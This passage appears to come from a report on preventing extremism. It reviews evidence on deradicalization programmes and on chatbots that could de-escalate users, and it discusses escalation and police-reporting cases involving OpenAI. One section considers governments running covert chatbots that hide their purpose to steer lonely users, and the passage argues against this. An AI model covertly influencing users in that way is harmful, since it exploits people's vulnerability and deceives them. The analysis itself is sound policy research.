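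In a more favourable review of prison programmes, the research project XCEPT (2022) considers the evidence of success good but warns that the programme followed a complete military defeat. Both groups had lost the war, so defeat alone cannot explain the difference between them. Defeat may still have been necessary for success, because the Tigers no longer had much glory to offer. In HuffPost, members of Kruglanski's team argue that militants resist change more when violence gave them more significance than their new life does. A movement that is still fighting would be harder to compete with.

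### Programmes for people who are not in prison

Jugl and colleagues screened about 14,000 reports and found only nine usable evaluations of prevention programmes, including the two Sri Lankan comparisons. On average, the programmes improved attitudes and other outcomes related to extremism by 0.50 standard deviations (0.26 to 0.74). But the results varied widely, and five of the nine evaluations had no comparison group, so their participants may have improved for reasons unrelated to the programmes or learned which answers the trainers wanted.

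The only randomized trial assigned 92 Muslim students in Pakistan to attend or not attend a single lecture and discussion meant to reduce hostility towards Jews. It had the largest effect on behaviour or intentions, at 1.22 standard deviations. The best-designed evaluation therefore supports arguing with beliefs, but provides no evidence on whether restoring significance works.

Two of the other programmes came closer to restoring significance. In the Netherlands, Muslim teenagers from migrant families spent three months working on their self-esteem, social skills and job prospects. Their attitudes improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant. An American programme brought people from different backgrounds together for activities such as preparing food for homeless people. Its 133 participants did 0.32 standard deviations better than 46 similar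 non-participants, but the outcomes included community engagement, which is close to what the programme consisted of. In Kenya, a discussion-based course improved attitudes by 1.09 standard deviations, while a measure of behaviour got worse by 0.59. These figures are unreliable because the course had only about two dozen participants, but they illustrate that attitudes can improve without behaviour improving too.

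Duindam, van Loon and Lösel (2025), in *Protective factors against extremism and violent radicalization in youth*, pooled 41 studies with 55,563 participants to examine what distinguishes young people who do not become extremists. Six of the 12 kinds of factor they examined were associated with less extremism.

| Protective factor | Correlation with extremism |
|---|---|
| School achievement | −0.21 |
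| Being female | −0.16 |
| Social and helpful behaviour | −0.14 |
| Positive parental involvement | −0.13 |
| Fair treatment by authorities | −0.11 |
| Positive contact with other groups | −0.10 |

Some of these could protect people by giving them a sense of worth. A pupil who does well earns respect, and a teenager who helps others has people who need her. But even the correlation for school achievement accounts for only about 4% of the variation in extremism, and extremist beliefs might lower a pupil's marks. A positive outlook on life was not among the six, which is weak evidence against the idea that feeling good about oneself protects people.

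### Talking to extremists one at a time

A chatbot would have to reach people through conversation rather than a year of classes. The nearest precedent with people who openly supported extremism is an Institute for Strategic Dialogue project on Facebook, which Facebook helped to fund. *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) describes how former extremists, survivors of attacks and professional counsellors sent private messages to people who showed signs of radicalization.

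The team began with 42,000 accounts that repeatedly engaged with certain extremist pages. Software narrowed these to about 7,000 whose owners seemed to use violent or dehumanizing language. Researchers then checked 1,600 by hand and selected just over 800. Among the extreme-right candidates, 72% were over 45, although discussions of radicalization focus mostly on young men.

The team contacted 70% of the candidates and had too few people to contact the rest. About 20% of those contacted replied. Roughly two-thirds of these exchanged at least five messages, and one in ten of these longer conversations showed signs of a positive effect, such as the person saying their beliefs had changed or asking to talk offline. That works out to seven or eight encouraging conversations from about 560 approaches.

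The project found that some people who support extremism will talk to a stranger who disagrees with them, but without a comparison group it cannot show that the messages changed anyone. The most successful messenger got replies from 46% of the people they approached, and one conversation ran to more than 500 exchanges. Conversations lasted longer when the messenger answered immediately, kept a casual or reflective tone and discussed extremism openly. A chatbot can always answer immediately, and it doesn't have to approach strangers because the user starts the conversation.

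### What a good reply would contain

A good reply to the man who wants immigrants punished for his humiliation would acknowledge the hurt and question the blame. It would also point him to other sources of worth and help him reach a human. The table separates what researchers have tested from what is still an inference.

| Step | With this user | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the hurt, not the explanation | Agree that being laughed at was humiliating, but not that immigrants caused it | AI replies can make people feel heard | Feeling heard makes people less open to violence |
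| Question the blame and the violence | Ask what immigrants had to do with it, and reject hurting anyone | AI conversations can weaken conspiracy beliefs for two months | The same works on a person's account of his own humiliation |
| Point to people and activities that confer worth | Suggest a friend he trusts, or a club that needs his skills | Programmes run by people, with mixed results | He will follow a chatbot's suggestion, and doing so will make violence less appealing |
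| Hand over to a human | Help him contact a counsellor or a service for people leaving extremism | Mental health chatbots can encourage people to seek help | The same works for people drawn to extremism |

Nobody has tested the four steps together. Claude de-escalated in tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which suggests that models can manage at least the first two steps, but the users in those tests were analysts.

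The chatbot's own praise is a poor substitute for the third step. Kruglanski describes an experiment in which participants played a rigged video game that they believed predicted their success in life. Those who failed were more likely than those who succeeded to want to do the next task in a group. If humiliated people look for company, a choir or a football team could provide it as well as an extremist movement could. The chatbot should suggest something specific that fits what the man is good at. If he has just described a humiliation, a suggestion to take up volunteering may sound like changing the subject.

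The last step works only if someone is available to help. The Facebook project already had more candidates than its staff could contact, and a popular chatbot could identify far more. Prevention workers told Blasiak that their field has no shared way to decide when to escalate a case. A company that wants its chatbot to hand users over to real services would need agreements with those services and would probably have to help pay for them.

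### Sympathy, dependence and secrecy

Sympathy could feed the man's grievance, but in Rathje's experiments one-sided facts made political views more extreme, while validation did not. This suggests that a chatbot can safely call the mockery cruel as long as it does not go on to build his case against immigrants. He might still mistake sympathy for agreement, so the chatbot should openly disagree with his accusation.

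A sympathetic chatbot might also replace the human ties it is supposed to restore. Ibrahim's three-week trial found only slight signs of this but was too short to settle the question, and Blasiak notes that researchers still know little about how long-term conversations with AI affect people's trust in human support. Designers could reduce the risk by judging the chatbot on whether users contact other people, not on how long they keep chatting. A company that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to encourage them, so outsiders should check its chatbot's effect on users' contact with other people.

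The objection to secret influence is harder to answer. A government could run a friendly chatbot that hides its purpose and steers lonely users away from extremism. The argument in favour is that people who distrust the state would never knowingly use its counter-extremism service. But a government that hides its role and uses a person's need to matter to influence them is using a recruiter's methods, even if its aim is better, and comes close to exploiting the person whose significance it is trying to restore.

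*Artificial Intelligence Agents in Counter-Extremism* (2025) compares open analysis, open conversation and covert engagement by AI. It concludes that covert engagement faces insurmountable legal, ethical and strategic barriers, and favours chatbots that are open about what they are and designed with help from religious communities. The argument is conceptual and the paper reports no trial, but it is right that exposure of a covert programme would confirm what extremists already say about the state. Openness may not make chatbots much less persuasive, since labelling political messages as AI-generated did not make those messages less persuasive. Admitting that a chatbot is there to prevent extremism could put people off more than admitting that it is an AI, but no one has tested this.

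### When to call the police

Unlike a handover to a counsellor, a report to the police does not require the person's agreement. The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows how hard deciding whether to report someone can be. OpenAI's safety team flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence and the company then banned the account, but it did not alert the police. About eight months later, the 18-year-old killed eight people, including five pupils aged 12 and 13.

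British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). If so, the company ignored the people best placed to judge. But attackers are so rare that a rule broad enough to catch them all would mostly report harmless users. Outsiders cannot tell how clearly the shooter's account stood out. OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026) and is contesting an order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

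The ban was a weak response. It stopped the attacker from using that account, but it didn't give anyone who could help a reason to get in touch.

A case in Florida shows what reporting users to the authorities can achieve. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and he was soon describing plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *USA Today*. OpenAI told the FBI, and police arrested him in May. He later pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. OpenAI had overwhelming reason to report him because he had a specific victim and a deadline, and was already harassing her. The record that police received contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so we cannot tell from it whether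 the chatbot calmed him or encouraged him.

Reporting may also drive away the people who most need to talk. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the same case, warns that users who fear surveillance may censor themselves and hide the risk. It compares this to a therapist's conflict between keeping a patient's confidence and warning a possible victim. American law lets companies disclose messages in an emergency but leaves them to set their own standards.

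OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The company gave no breakdown, and Rijo notes that it gave no baseline either (*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The number could reflect too much caution or too much leniency. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report in 2027. The report would be much more useful if it included how many accounts staff reviewed, how many referrals uncovered a real danger and how many were mistakes. Anthropic has not published its threshold for reporting users either (Brinsa, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, 2026).

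OpenAI is also working on ways for ChatGPT to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence. This would prevent the chatbot from making things worse, but a humiliated user may experience it as another rejection and move to a service with weaker safeguards. Offering the user a person to contact before ending the conversation would be better.

A reasonable rule is for companies to report users who describe a credible plan to hurt someone, and to offer voluntary help to users who have only a grievance or extremist sympathies. Companies should tell users about the rule in advance and have trained people decide each case. They would still miss some attackers who never describe a plan, and report some people who would never carry out the plan they described.

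The rule also has to depend on where the user lives. Davey and colleagues advise against running online interventions in countries without referral systems that respect human rights, because the people identified could face unlawful detention, torture or killing. Sri Lanka's rehabilitation centres show that such abuse can happen even in a programme meant to help. In a country without these protections, a company should pass on a user's messages only to prevent an imminent attack, if at all.
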